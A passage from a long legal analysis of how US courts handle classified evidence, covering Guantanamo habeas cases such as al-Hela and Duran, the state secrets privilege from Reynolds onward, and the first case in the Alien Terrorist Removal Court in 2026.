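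Lamberth had reason to doubt that the prisoners could simply complain later. In an earlier case, the government had refused to let a lawyer meet a prisoner until she had written proof that he wanted her to represent him, which she could not get without meeting him. Lamberth also saw no reason to change the court's order, writing, "If it ain't broke, don't fix it." He found no record that the order had endangered classified information in nearly four years, and the government could not explain what problem the memorandum would solve.

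Lamberth could have ruled more narrowly, because he found that all six prisoners had either active cases or plans for new ones, which entitled them to the court's protection even under the government's own test. His broader ruling left the court, rather than the government, to decide when another prisoner's plans were definite enough. The ruling covered only litigation in the federal courts, and he left open which rules applied to the separate boards that review whether a prisoner still needs to be held.

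### What changed in 2025

The court continued to use the stricter 2009 order for prisoners whose cases involved compartmented information. *In Re* (Hogan, 2009) extended it to another case that May. The court later issued an amended version in *Al-Hawsawi v. Biden* for Mustafa al-Hawsawi, one of the men accused in the September 11 attacks.

On January 8, 2025, Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia signed the *Second Amended Protective Order for Habeas Cases Involving Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2025). It covers two cases that the same prisoner brought under the names Nashwan al-Tamir and Nashwan al-Ramer Abdulrazzaq. He had filed the second that month to stop the government from sending him to a prison in Iraq.

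| Rule | General order, September 2008 | Stricter order, as amended January 9, 2009 | Al-Tamir order, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance a lawyer needs | Secret or higher | Top Secret with SCI access | Top Secret with SCI access |
| How lawyers must treat a prisoner's words before review | Classified, with no level stated | Top Secret and compartmented | Secret |
| Sharing secrets with lawyers in related cases | Allowed when necessary for effective representation | Only with official permission | Only with official permission |
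| Where a prisoner's filings go first | Public docket, if the lawyer sees no sign of secrets | Security officer, except some routine requests | Security officer, except some routine requests |
| Time to review notes in English | Seven business days | Seven business days | Seven business days |

The main change from 2009 is that lawyers must treat what al-Tamir tells them as Secret, rather than as Top Secret and compartmented, until the privilege team has reviewed it. The new level applies to his letters, the notes his lawyers take at meetings and anything else they learn from him. The government had by then declassified much about the CIA program, which may explain the change, but the order gives no reason for it.

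His lawyers probably gain little in practice. At Guantanamo, a rule that confines Top Secret compartmented material to designated areas no longer automatically covers their notes. But they must still keep classified notes in the secure facility, and the notes still go there by secure electronic transfer or government courier. Anyone who represents him still needs the higher clearance, so the lower classification level does not make it easier to find a lawyer.

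Much of the rest of the order is old text. It still refers to typewriter ribbons and cites the executive order on classification that President Obama replaced in 2009.

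## Al-Hela and Duran: secret evidence and delay in habeas cases

Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni businessman, waited almost fourteen years for a judge to decide whether the government could lawfully hold him at Guantanamo. The judge used some evidence so secret that al-Hela's lawyers never saw it, although they had security clearances. Guled Hassan Duran, a Somali who filed a habeas petition in November 2016, was still waiting for a hearing on it in May 2026. The protective orders in such cases set rules for how lawyers handle secrets but left open how much a judge may rely on evidence the prisoner's lawyers have not seen, and how long a prisoner should have to wait.

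The D.C. Circuit's *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023) recounts the trial court's findings about Al-Hela. He became sheikh of his tribe in 1983 and did business in property, medicines, used cars, weapons and oil. He also supported a Yemeni security agency that was deporting "Afghan Arabs," who had settled in Yemen after fighting the Soviets in Afghanistan. In September 2002 he traveled to Cairo on business and disappeared. He arrived at Guantanamo two years later. The government accused him of going beyond the deportation program to help members of al Qaeda and an allied group travel, and of supporting bombings by Yemeni militants. Helping an extremist leave Yemen could be official business or aid to terrorism, so the case depended largely on whom he had helped and why.

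### Who saw the evidence

The government filed its factual return in late 2010, five years after al-Hela's petition. It contained a narrative and 63 exhibits, many of them classified. His lawyers had Secret clearances and could read all of it. Al-Hela received a broad, unclassified overview of most of the facts and allegations. He objected that he could not answer accusations he had not seen. In May 2016 the trial judge refused to order further disclosure because it would reveal intelligence sources and methods.

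The government gave the lawyers more than 500 further documents, including material that might help al-Hela and answers to the lawyers' requests. Many of these were classified too, so the lawyers could not show them to him. They could, however, ask to show him classified records of his own statements. If the government would not declassify a record or offer an acceptable substitute, the judge could settle the dispute.

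Some documents were Top Secret or SCI, which al-Hela's lawyers were not cleared to read, and the government asked the judge to review these without them. A few might have helped al-Hela. The government did not think they would, but wanted a ruling to be sure it had met its duty to disclose. Most were incriminating, and the government wanted the judge to weigh them against al-Hela without letting his lawyers read even a classified summary.

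Before hearing from the government alone, the judge let al-Hela's lawyers explain why certain kinds of document would help his case. At least once, the judge disagreed with the government and ordered it to hand over helpful material. He was also reluctant to use incriminating evidence that the lawyers had not seen. In private hearings in April 2015 and in orders until January 2018, he denied many of the government's requests to withhold entire documents. He made officials justify every redaction and rejected some of their reasons. They also had to write substitutes for the most sensitive passages so that the rest of the document could be downgraded to Secret and given to the lawyers, and he sent back substitutes that gave too little information.

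In the invented case of Yusuf and the Afghan training camp, suppose American agencies intercepted a call in which a man told his brother that he had met Yusuf at the camp, and the interception is Top Secret. A vague substitute might read, "The government has information placing Yusuf at the camp." A more detailed one might read, "In a private conversation in 2002, a man who had been at the camp told a relative that he met Yusuf there in March 2001." With the second version, Yusuf's lawyer still cannot find the man, but she knows to produce the photograph of her client at a wedding in Yemen that month, and she can argue that the man may have been boasting.

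Several times, the government withdrew a document rather than give al-Hela's lawyers the fuller version. It also agreed not to rely on any passage it had blacked out. For each document, the judge thus gave the government a choice similar to the one CIPA imposes in criminal trials, to disclose a secret or do without it. By the end, only a handful of documents supporting the detention were still shown to the judge alone.

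Al-Hela was the only live witness at the hearing. The rest of the evidence was affidavits and documents. In January 2019 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that al-Hela had more likely than not been part of al Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces, or had substantially supported them.

### The Mathews test

A three-judge appeals panel upheld Lamberth's ruling in 2020. Two of the judges also held that Guantanamo prisoners have no protection under the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which forbids the government to take a person's liberty without a fair procedure. The full court set that decision aside and reheard the due process claims, with ten judges taking part. It ruled in April 2023.

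All ten rejected al-Hela's complaints about procedure, but for different reasons. Judge Robert Wilkins, writing for six of them, assumed that the clause applied and found that al-Hela had received whatever it would require. To decide that, he used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The court weighs:

1. the private interest at stake, which here was al-Hela's freedom;
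2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far other safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four Supreme Court justices had applied the same test to an American citizen held as an enemy combatant. They found weighty interests on both sides: the prisoner's in his freedom, and the government's in keeping enemy fighters from returning to battle. The second factor was therefore decisive for al-Hela, who had to show that a different procedure would prevent enough mistakes to justify the burden it would impose.

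Al-Hela first challenged the standard of proof. He argued that the government should have to justify his detention by clear and convincing evidence, as a state must before committing someone to a mental hospital. Wilkins accepted that a higher standard would prevent some wrongful detentions. But he thought that wrongly releasing an enemy fighter could do far more harm than wrongly releasing a psychiatric patient, and he noted that Army regulations also use the lower standard to decide a captive's status. He concluded that al-Hela could fairly "share the risk of error nearly equally with U.S. society". This argument is stronger for someone captured last month than for someone held for two decades, because a mistaken detention harms the prisoner more every year while the danger he poses probably shrinks.

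### Latif and the presumption of regularity

Al-Hela also objected to the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In a Guantanamo case, a judge who applies it to an interrogation report presumes that the report identifies the right speaker and summarizes his words accurately, but not that he told the truth. If an interrogator reports that an informer claimed to have seen Yusuf at the camp on March 9, the judge presumes that the informer made the claim, but the government still has to persuade the judge to believe the informer.

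This limited version of the presumption comes from *Latif v. Obama*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2011. Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, said he had gone to Pakistan and Afghanistan for medical treatment. The government relied on a report of an interview soon after his capture, in which he supposedly admitted training and serving with the Taliban. A trial judge found the report too unreliable and ordered his release. The appeals court set that order aside because the judge had not applied the presumption to the report. Judge David Tatel objected in dissent that officials had produced the report in "the fog of war", by a secret method the court knew almost nothing about. Latif died at Guantanamo in September 2012, before any new ruling on his petition.

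His case shows the limits of distinguishing between an accurate record of a statement and proof that the statement is true. A judge can accept the record of an informer's statement and still doubt the informer. But an accurate record of a prisoner's own confession may be nearly the whole case against him, and his main defense may be that he never said it. Al-Hela similarly argued that earlier statements in the government's files, which conflicted with some of his testimony, had been mistranslated.

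Wilkins upheld the presumption, and Tatel joined his opinion. Without it, Wilkins wrote, the government would have to bring soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers from around the world to vouch for dozens of reports that they might not remember writing. He acknowledged that such records had contained transcription errors. But a prisoner could rebut the presumption by pointing to inconsistencies within or between reports, and Lamberth had given al-Hela chances to do so.

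That is a good reason not to summon every author, but a judge could drop the presumption only when a disputed report matters to the outcome. The judge could then ask the government for the interpreter's notes or a statement from the interrogator. A prisoner who cannot read the report will also struggle to find the inconsistencies that would rebut it.

Much of the evidence was hearsay, or statements made outside court. Some had several layers, such as an unnamed source telling an officer what another man had told him, and in many documents the government had hidden the speaker's name. The case management order allowed hearsay if it was reliable and better evidence would be too burdensome or dangerous to produce. Wilkins accepted this because *Hamdi* had allowed hearsay and because Lamberth had tested each statement against the others. Lamberth had also excluded or refused to rely on some of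 the government's hearsay, and had explained why he preferred some accounts to others.

### Evidence only the judge saw

The court found Al-Hela's last complaint the hardest to resolve. The government argued that *Al Odah*, the 2009 decision on when a lawyer must see classified evidence, already settled it. Wilkins disagreed because *Al Odah* concerned what a lawyer may see while preparing a reply, whereas the judge in this case decided it using some evidence that Al-Hela's lawyers never saw. He wrote that a prisoner cannot rebut evidence if his lawyer does not receive even a classified summary of it.

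The court still ruled against al-Hela, but said that "the question is close". According to the government's lawyer, Lamberth had relied on the secret documents four times to decide whether to believe a source, whom he believed three times and disbelieved once. He also used secret material as one of several reasons to reject the mistranslation claim. Wilkins listed what had made the procedure acceptable, including that the judge had scrutinized substitutes and redactions and had read only a small amount of evidence alone, and added, "We doubt that anything less would suffice."

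Wilkins may have understated the importance of these four uses. In a case built on anonymous hearsay, the main question can be whether to believe a source, and lawyers cannot rebut a judge's reasons for believing him without seeing them. The public version of the opinion does not identify the three sources or show how much of the case depended on them.

Even the appeals judges struggled to find out what Lamberth had read. The government did not tell them how he had ruled on each of its requests, the docket did not at first list all of the private hearings, and the exhibit list did not show which secret exhibits he had considered. The judges eventually reassembled the record with help from his court and the government. In an ordinary appeal, the losing side would point out such gaps, but al-Hela's lawyers did not know what was missing.

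The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed a brief supporting al-Hela and opposing the use of ex parte evidence. A criminal court would not have allowed such evidence. In Abu Ali's criminal case, for example, jurors should not have read details hidden from him, even though his cleared lawyer had seen them. The difference is partly that habeas judges, unlike jurors, can give reasons for their findings, but a judge who reads a document alone can misunderstand it as easily as a juror can.

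The court did not decide whether a judge may rely on secret evidence when the prisoner's lawyers have the clearance to read it, or when the government has unreasonably refused them that clearance. Al-Hela's lawyers said in a footnote that the government should have let them apply for Top Secret clearances, but they pointed to nothing in the record showing that they had asked. They also had not tried to bring in a colleague who already had one, and the omission may have deprived their client of his best argument.

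### What the other judges thought

Judge Cornelia Pillard joined Wilkins and wrote separately, with two colleagues, to defend the assumption that due process could apply. She argued that *Boumediene* rested on the United States' complete control over the base and did not limit that reasoning to habeas corpus. In her view, if the government could escape the Constitution by leasing land from Cuba, it could switch constitutional rights on and off at will.

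Judge Neomi Rao thought the law was already settled. In *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), the Supreme Court had refused Fifth Amendment rights to enemy prisoners held abroad, and she read later cases, including one from 2020, as confirming that foreigners outside American territory have no constitutional rights. In her view, *Boumediene* extended only habeas corpus to Guantanamo. Judge Raymond Randolph also would have held that due process did not apply. Wilkins's replies show that Randolph objected to using *Mathews* in cases involving deprivations of liberty or national security.

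Rao called the majority's approach "at best a pyrrhic victory" for prisoners who had sought greater rights. She was right about al-Hela, who lost on every complaint about procedure. The majority's list of what made the procedure fair may still matter to other prisoners, because a trial judge who accepted secret evidence without demanding substitutes, or who relied on it heavily, would now be giving a prisoner less protection than the court approved.

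The six judges sent one issue back to the trial court, al-Hela's argument that the government had lost its authority to detain him. He based it on the Periodic Review Board's June 2021 finding that he no longer posed a significant threat. The board is a panel of officials from several agencies that reviews whether prisoners still need to be held. The court also left open whether a war that continues "essentially in name only" can justify detention. It never returned to either question in his case. In January 2025 the government sent him to Oman with ten other Yemenis. The Washington Examiner's *Fifteen prisoners remain at Guantanamo Bay after latest transfers* names the other ten.

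### How often prisoners won

Prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases but only one of the next twelve, according to *No Hearing Habeas* (2012), by Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University's law school. The appeals court vacated that one win, which was Latif's.

The researchers date the turning point to July 2010, when the D.C. Circuit decided *Al-Adahi v. Obama*. The court reversed a prisoner's victory and told trial judges to stop testing each piece of evidence in isolation, because several weak pieces can add up to a strong case. In 2011 it also reversed the victory of Uthman Abdul Rahim Mohammed Uthman, who later challenged the military's memorandum on lawyers' visits. Uthman left for Oman in the same group as al-Hela, nearly fourteen years after the reversal.

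Denbeaux had represented Guantanamo prisoners himself, and twelve cases is a small sample. The government may also have released the men against whom it had the least evidence, which would have left stronger cases for it to defend. But the fall is too steep to ignore, and it fits what the appeals court was telling trial judges to do. Prisoners' wins were rare enough that it made news in October 2021 when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the government had no lawful basis to hold Asadullah Haroon Gul, an Afghan.

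The rule in *Al-Adahi* is sound when the pieces of evidence are independent. If three strangers each say they probably saw Yusuf at the camp, their reports are more convincing together than any one alone. But if one informer gave the same account to three interrogators, the three reports are almost no more convincing than one. A lawyer who reads them with the names blacked out may be unable to tell whether they came from one source or three. Combined with the presumption that each report is accurate, the rule makes hidden identities more harmful to the prisoner's case.

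### Duran's undecided motions

Guled Hassan Duran's case included a dispute over the identities of anonymous sources. American authorities took custody of him in Djibouti in March 2004, and the CIA held him in secret until September 2006, when he arrived at Guantanamo. He has never been charged with a crime. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2026), which his lawyers filed with the D.C. Circuit, describes what has happened in his habeas case since then.

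The government filed its factual return in May 2017, six months after Duran's petition, and that September the judge issued an order governing the exchange of evidence. On September 30, 2019, Duran's lawyers asked the judge to compel the government to disclose more. That December the government asked for permission to withhold material. The two sides argued these motions in a long classified hearing in October 2020. Duran's lawyers asked who certain anonymous sources were and how witnesses whose names they knew had come to make their statements. They also objected repeatedly to the government's private filings.

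In November 2022, Duran's lawyers asked for a conference to get the case moving, according to *Duran v. Trump*, the Center for Constitutional Rights' page about the case. In July 2023 they filed a third motion, asking to question someone in a classified deposition. At a second classified hearing that August, Duran himself spoke to the judge. His lawyers argued that *Al-Hela* required the judge to look more closely at anything the government had withheld. Both sides submitted a schedule leading to a trial at the judge's request, but the judge never adopted it.

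That December the government asked to change its factual return. The judge agreed ten days later, without waiting for Duran's lawyers to respond. On September 30, 2024, exactly five years after the first motion, the judge wrote that rulings should come within 30 days "[a]bsent extraordinary circumstances". No rulings had come by August 2025, when court staff told the lawyers that the judge was still considering the motions and needed nothing more from them. The next month the lawyers filed a formal request for rulings, which the government did not oppose.

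On May 6, 2026, Duran's lawyers asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order telling a lower court to do its duty, in case No. 26-5151. They asked the appeals judges to grant Duran's habeas petition and order his release. If the judges would not do that, the lawyers asked them to order the trial court to decide promptly and to have Duran moved in the meantime to the part of the base that houses migrants, where he could speak more freely with his family. The lawyers submitted a classified addendum on the undecided motions through the court security officer.

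Duran's lawyers have a strong case for a prompt ruling. The habeas statute requires courts to deal with petitions quickly, and *Boumediene* held that prisoners who had already waited years should not bear the burden of more delay. Without a ruling, Duran has nothing to appeal. The request for outright release is more ambitious. His lawyers say both sides agree he should leave, since the review board approved his transfer in 2021 and a committee of senior officials, including Cabinet members, unanimously confirmed it. But Congress has said the board does not decide whether a detention is lawful, and no court has yet ruled on whether the board's approval ends the government's authority to hold a prisoner.

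Whatever the appeals court has done with the petition, Duran was still at Guantánamo on August 12, 2026, according to Amnesty International USA's *Transfer the Three People Cleared to Leave Guantánamo* (2026).

### How much of the delay came from secrecy

| Case and period | What was happening | Part played by secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Hela, May 2005 to June 2008 | Government and prisoners fought over whether courts could hear the cases | Small |
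| Al-Hela, late 2010 to January 2018 | The two sides and the judge worked through classified evidence | Large |
| Al-Hela, June 2021 to January 2025 | Officials had approved his transfer, but he remained at Guantanamo | Small |
| Duran, September 2019 to August 2023 | The two sides argued over what the government could withhold | Large |
| Duran, August 2023 to May 2026 | The judge had the arguments but did not rule on the motions | Unclear |
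| Duran, 2021 to May 2026 | Officials had approved his transfer, but he remained at Guantanamo | Small |

Some of the delay that secrecy caused in al-Hela's case helped him. The judge spent months making the government write better substitutes and justify its redactions, while a faster judge might have read the documents without the lawyers. Higher clearances for the lawyers would have avoided part of that work, because a lawyer who can read a Top Secret document does not need a Secret version of it.

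Duran's wait since August 2023 is harder to explain, because no rule about classified evidence prevented a ruling. Deciding whether to reveal an anonymous source is difficult, and the judge may have had secret material to consider, including a sealed letter that the government sent in February 2024. CIPA sets deadlines for appeals over classified information during a criminal trial, but the Guantanamo orders set none for a judge's rulings, so a prisoner's motion can go undecided for years.

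The delays after approval had mostly political and diplomatic causes, which did not depend on classified evidence. Michigan Public's *U.S. transfers 11 Yemeni prisoners from Guantánamo to Oman* (2025) reported that officials had cleared one of the eleven men as early as 2010. In the fall of 2023, the Biden administration was about to send the group to Oman but stopped after some members of Congress objected and Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, according to a later report by Michigan Public (2025).

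For Duran, delays in litigation and diplomacy reinforce each other. Congress has banned the transfer of Guantanamo prisoners to Somalia, so the government must find another country that will take him, and senior officials must certify the arrangements. His lawyers say a court order for his release would lift both requirements. A ruling in his favor could therefore end the diplomatic delay, but he cannot get one until the court decides the motions about secret evidence. He also needs regular hospital treatment for serious intestinal illness, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Somali Man Detained at Guantánamo for 20 Years Asks Federal Appeals Court* (2026).

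### The men who remain

Fifteen men were still at Guantanamo in September 2026, according to an Associated Press story published in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Man accused of ties to bin Laden has 20-year Guantanamo detention reviewed* (2026). When Duran's lawyers filed their petition in May, military prosecutors had charged nine of the fifteen, of whom two had been convicted and one was unfit to stand trial. Three others, including Duran, had approval to leave, and the remaining three had been neither charged nor approved to leave.

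One of those last three was Abu Zubaydah, whose interrogation tapes the CIA destroyed. In September 2026 the review board considered his case for about twenty minutes in a session reporters could watch by video. An official said he had "probably" been one of bin Laden's most trusted facilitators. The rules did not allow Zubaydah to speak, but his lawyer replied that after more than two decades the government could still offer only a probable association, and that the chief military prosecutor now thought charges unlikely.

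According to his lawyers, Duran is the only prisoner who has been approved to leave, faces no charges and has an active habeas case. Their petition doesn't give the number of active cases among all fifteen prisoners, but others have been in court recently. Nashwan al-Tamir had two habeas cases in January 2025, when Judge Sullivan signed the newest protective order. Ammar al-Baluchi, one of the men charged over the September 11 attacks, has a habeas case that dates from 2008. In late 2025 he asked the Supreme Court, in *Al Baluchi v. Hegseth* (2025), to review a dispute from that case over the treatment of sick and injured prisoners.

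## Civil suits and deportation cases, where the Act does not apply

The Guantanamo judges wrote their own rules because Congress had given them none. Judges in ordinary civil suits have no statute like CIPA either. In those suits, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to remove a document from the case altogether, not just keep it from the other side's lawyers. Deportation is also a civil matter, but Congress has written a special procedure for deporting people on classified evidence, which the government first used in 2026.

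### The privilege in three steps

The Supreme Court set out the modern rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). First, the head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the privilege after considering the matter personally. Liu (2009) notes in *The State Secrets Privilege and Other Limits on Litigation Involving Classified Information* that this is easy to do in writing. Courts have occasionally excused the lack of a formal claim. In 1979, for example, the Second Circuit kept documents from the inventor of a coding device who was suing the government for patent infringement. The director of the NSA had not formally claimed the privilege, but had sworn that disclosing the documents would be a crime.

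The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge looks. Sometimes the department's description is enough. In other cases judges read the document themselves, as the Ninth Circuit did with the top-secret paper the government had mistakenly given to the Islamic charity that sued in Portland.

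If the claim is valid, the privilege is absolute, however much the other side needs the evidence. The judge excludes the evidence and decides whether the suit can continue without it. The government does not have to replace it with a summary or an admission of facts.

### Reynolds and the accident report

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the thirteen men aboard died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the survivors' statements. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to let him read them first. When it refused, he ruled that the government had been negligent.

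The Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's decision. The Air Force had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew, so the justices thought the women had another way to prove negligence. They accepted that the report probably mentioned the secret equipment, and held that a judge who is satisfied that disclosure would risk exposing military secrets should not insist on reading the evidence, even alone in chambers. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

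The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it online in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make exhaust system changes it had ordered to reduce the risk of fire. It did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families tried to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the courts. The Third Circuit refused in 2005 because it thought the original secrecy claim could be read to cover the workings of the bomber as well as the equipment it carried.

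Even on that generous reading, a judge who had read the report could have considered giving the widows the pages about the engine. Under *Reynolds*, judges may look at such documents but often need not, although looking would have helped in that case. The trial judge had decided the disputed issue against the government because it refused to produce the report, and *Reynolds* took away that penalty. Congress later gave judges in criminal cases the same penalty, in section 6(e) of CIPA.

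### An aircraft nobody could litigate

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), secrecy prevented both sides from winning. The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth aircraft. The companies fell behind schedule and went over budget. In 1991 the Navy canceled the $4.8 billion contract and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion it had already paid.

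The companies sued, arguing that the delays were partly the government's fault because it had learned a great deal about stealth from earlier secret aircraft and failed to share it. Discovery on this point led to the disclosure of military secrets, even though the lawyers worked under security restrictions. The Air Force then claimed the privilege to stop further inquiry into what the government had known.

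A trial court awarded the companies $1.2 billion, and an appeals court later let the government treat them as having defaulted. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both results. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that when secrecy makes a plausible defense impossible to judge, the court should leave the parties "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door". The companies could keep the $1.35 billion but could not collect the $1.2 billion. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the government had owed the companies the information, and the parties settled in 2014.

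Scalia reasoned that companies that agree to build a secret aircraft accept the risk that a court will be unable to resolve a dispute about it. That reasoning is fair to two large defense contractors, who could allow for the risk in their price, but the widows in *Reynolds* had not agreed to any such risk.

Courts are even stricter about contracts for spying. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court dismissed a claim by a Civil War spy's estate for his unpaid wages. In 2005 it confirmed that courts must dismiss such suits at the outset, even if the government has not formally claimed privilege. If the CIA had never paid Ruth Keller for the cameras she supplied under her secret contract, she might be unable to sue for the money. But if the government prosecuted her, she could demand that a judge consider the same contract as evidence.

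### Who bears the loss

The Court in *Reynolds* said it would be "unconscionable" for the government to prosecute people while withholding what might help them, but it treated civil cases differently because a government that has been sued did not choose to be in court. That is a good reason not to copy the criminal rule exactly, but a weaker reason to make the other side bear nearly the whole loss.

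In *Halkin v. Helms* (1982), the plaintiffs had evidence that the CIA had targeted them, but needed secret evidence to prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their suit because they could not prove their claim without it. Two years later, in *Molerio v. FBI*, a man said that the FBI had rejected him for a job because of his father's links to socialist groups. The FBI said it had a lawful reason that was a state secret. The appeals judges read the explanation in private, agreed with the FBI and dismissed the claim because the government could not openly prove its defense.

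Courts dismiss some suits before anyone has gathered evidence. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, said the CIA had seized him and held him in a secret prison. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his suit in 2007 because any attempt to prove or disprove his story would reveal how the agency was organized. Liu contrasts this with a 2009 ruling that let a similar suit proceed against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries that tortured them. The full Ninth Circuit dismissed that suit too in 2010, by six votes to five.

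The department that claims the privilege is often the defendant or closely connected to it, and a successful claim may win the case. In a criminal case, the same department would have to decide whether protecting the secret was worth giving up a conviction. In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy of defending the privilege only where disclosure could cause significant harm, and never to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. But a plaintiff cannot enforce that policy in court.

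### The 2022 decisions and the software suit

In March 2022 the Supreme Court decided two privilege cases, both in the government's favor. Abu Zubaydah, the Guantanamo prisoner whose interrogation tapes the CIA destroyed, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland, but the American government had never confirmed it. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Court held that the contractors' testimony could amount to official confirmation and might damage cooperation with foreign intelligence services. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, writing that judges should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens".

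In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in California said that an FBI informant had spied on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets a judge privately review whether electronic surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit had held that this procedure replaced the privilege in such cases, as a trial judge had in 2008. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but did not decide whether the privilege required dismissal. After *Fazaga*, a statute that gives judges a way to review secrets does not displace the privilege unless Congress makes that clear.

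The privilege also applies in cases that do not involve prisoners or spies. In 2026 it ended the patent and copyright suit over identification software that Law360 reported. Whether or not the claim had merit, the defendant in such a case controls the best evidence of how it used the software.

### A court for deporting people on secret evidence

The government brings deportation cases itself, so it cannot say that someone else forced it into court. Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996 to remove noncitizens accused of terrorism. Lawmakers thought suspects were exploiting ordinary deportation procedures to delay their departure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026). They also wanted the government to be able to use classified evidence without endangering intelligence sharing with other countries.

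The Chief Justice chooses the court's five judges from federal trial judges in different circuits. To start a case, the Attorney General files a secret application. One judge must find probable cause that the person is an "alien terrorist", as immigration law defines the term, and that ordinary deportation proceedings would put national security at risk. At a public hearing, the government must then show that its accusation is more likely true than not. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer gets one at public expense, which does not happen in ordinary immigration proceedings. But the person cannot ask for asylum or have evidence excluded because the government obtained it illegally.

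The judge reads the classified evidence alone, and the government must write an unclassified summary of it. Under the U.S. Code's *Alien Terrorist Removal Procedures* (2023), the judge may approve the summary only if it is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If it falls short, the government has 15 days to correct it. If the new version is also inadequate, the case ends unless the judge finds that:

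1. the person's continued presence in the country would likely cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury;
2. giving the person the summary would likely cause harm of the same kind.

If the judge makes both findings, the hearing continues. The person receives a statement that no summary is possible, and the judge may still rely on the secret evidence. This would not be allowed in a criminal trial, because Abu Ali's case established that the government cannot convict a defendant on evidence it hides from him.

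Lawful permanent residents (green card holders) get some protection when there is no summary. The judge appoints a special attorney with a security clearance, who reads the classified evidence and challenges its truth in a closed session. A special attorney who discloses the evidence to the client or the client's other lawyers faces a fine, 10 to 25 years in prison, or both. An appeal to the D.C. Circuit is automatic unless the resident waives it, and the appeals judges examine the facts afresh. According to the U.S. Code's *Removal hearing*, only the special attorney may speak for the resident on classified questions during the appeal.

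El-Hage's lawyers worked under a similar ban, but they ran his whole defense and could plan it with what they had read in mind. A special attorney is not even allowed to tell the main lawyer which part of the defense the secret evidence contradicts. If a report mistook "Ruthie" for Ruth Keller, as one did, a special attorney might think of asking the client what people call her, but a careful one might not risk a ten-year sentence by asking.

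Noncitizens without green cards get no special attorney. Vladeck argues in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case* (2026) that the hardest constitutional cases involve people who have lived lawfully in the country for a long time but are not permanent residents. He suspects that doubts about the procedure's fairness largely explain why no administration used it for thirty years. In 2001 Congress ordered the Attorney General to report on why the court had received no cases.

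### The case of Nazira Haji Zada

The court received its first application on July 15, 2026. Chief Judge Joan Ericksen heard the government's lawyers the next day. She had questions about how the person's alleged actions fitted the parts of the law the government had cited, and wrote that the court "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration". She granted the application after the government added to it. On July 28 the FBI arrested Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan with a green card, in Fort Worth, Texas.

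Haji Zada's son and son-in-law had already pleaded guilty over a plot to carry out a mass shooting for the Islamic State on Election Day in 2024. The government alleged that she had supported the plot, pledged loyalty to the group and worked to indoctrinate her children, but it did not charge her with a crime. Her lawyer, Matthew Farley, said the case was a way to avoid a criminal prosecution, which would have required a higher standard of proof.

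Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, described the first public hearing, on July 30. Ericksen asked the government's lawyer three times to explain the accusations before he read out most of an unclassified summary, which Farley said was only a few paragraphs long. The government offered 177 pages of evidence but had indicated it would not show the defense the classified material. Ericksen said she would follow "a CIPA model". She expected a specific reason for keeping each item secret, and said she would need a "pretty strong reason" to stop cleared defense lawyers from reading the classified evidence.

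Ericksen's approach went further than the statute, which provides for a special attorney only when the government cannot give a summary. It would have let Haji Zada's regular lawyers see the evidence once they had clearances, as in many criminal cases, and one of the two lawyers already had a clearance. The government instead cited the provision that lets a hearing continue without a summary, and Ericksen told it to put its argument in writing.

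The lawyers then filed a motion for access to the classified evidence, saying they would otherwise go into the hearing on her release "completely blind". The government would not hand over the evidence without a court order, according to Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026). The lawyers also complained, in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Request for Public Filing* (2026), that the government had marked all its electronic evidence "confidential", although the protective order reserved that label for sensitive material. The label barred them from quoting any of that evidence publicly without permission.

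On August 10 Ericksen postponed the release hearing and told the government to provide more information, as NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S* reported. The statute lets the judge release a permanent resident on conditions while the case continues. But a week later, in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026), Ericksen wrote that she could find no judicial agency with authority to supervise those conditions. It was also unclear whether the FBI could hold someone in a criminal jail for a civil case. She set a new hearing for August 27 and said she would consider the constitutional objections separately.

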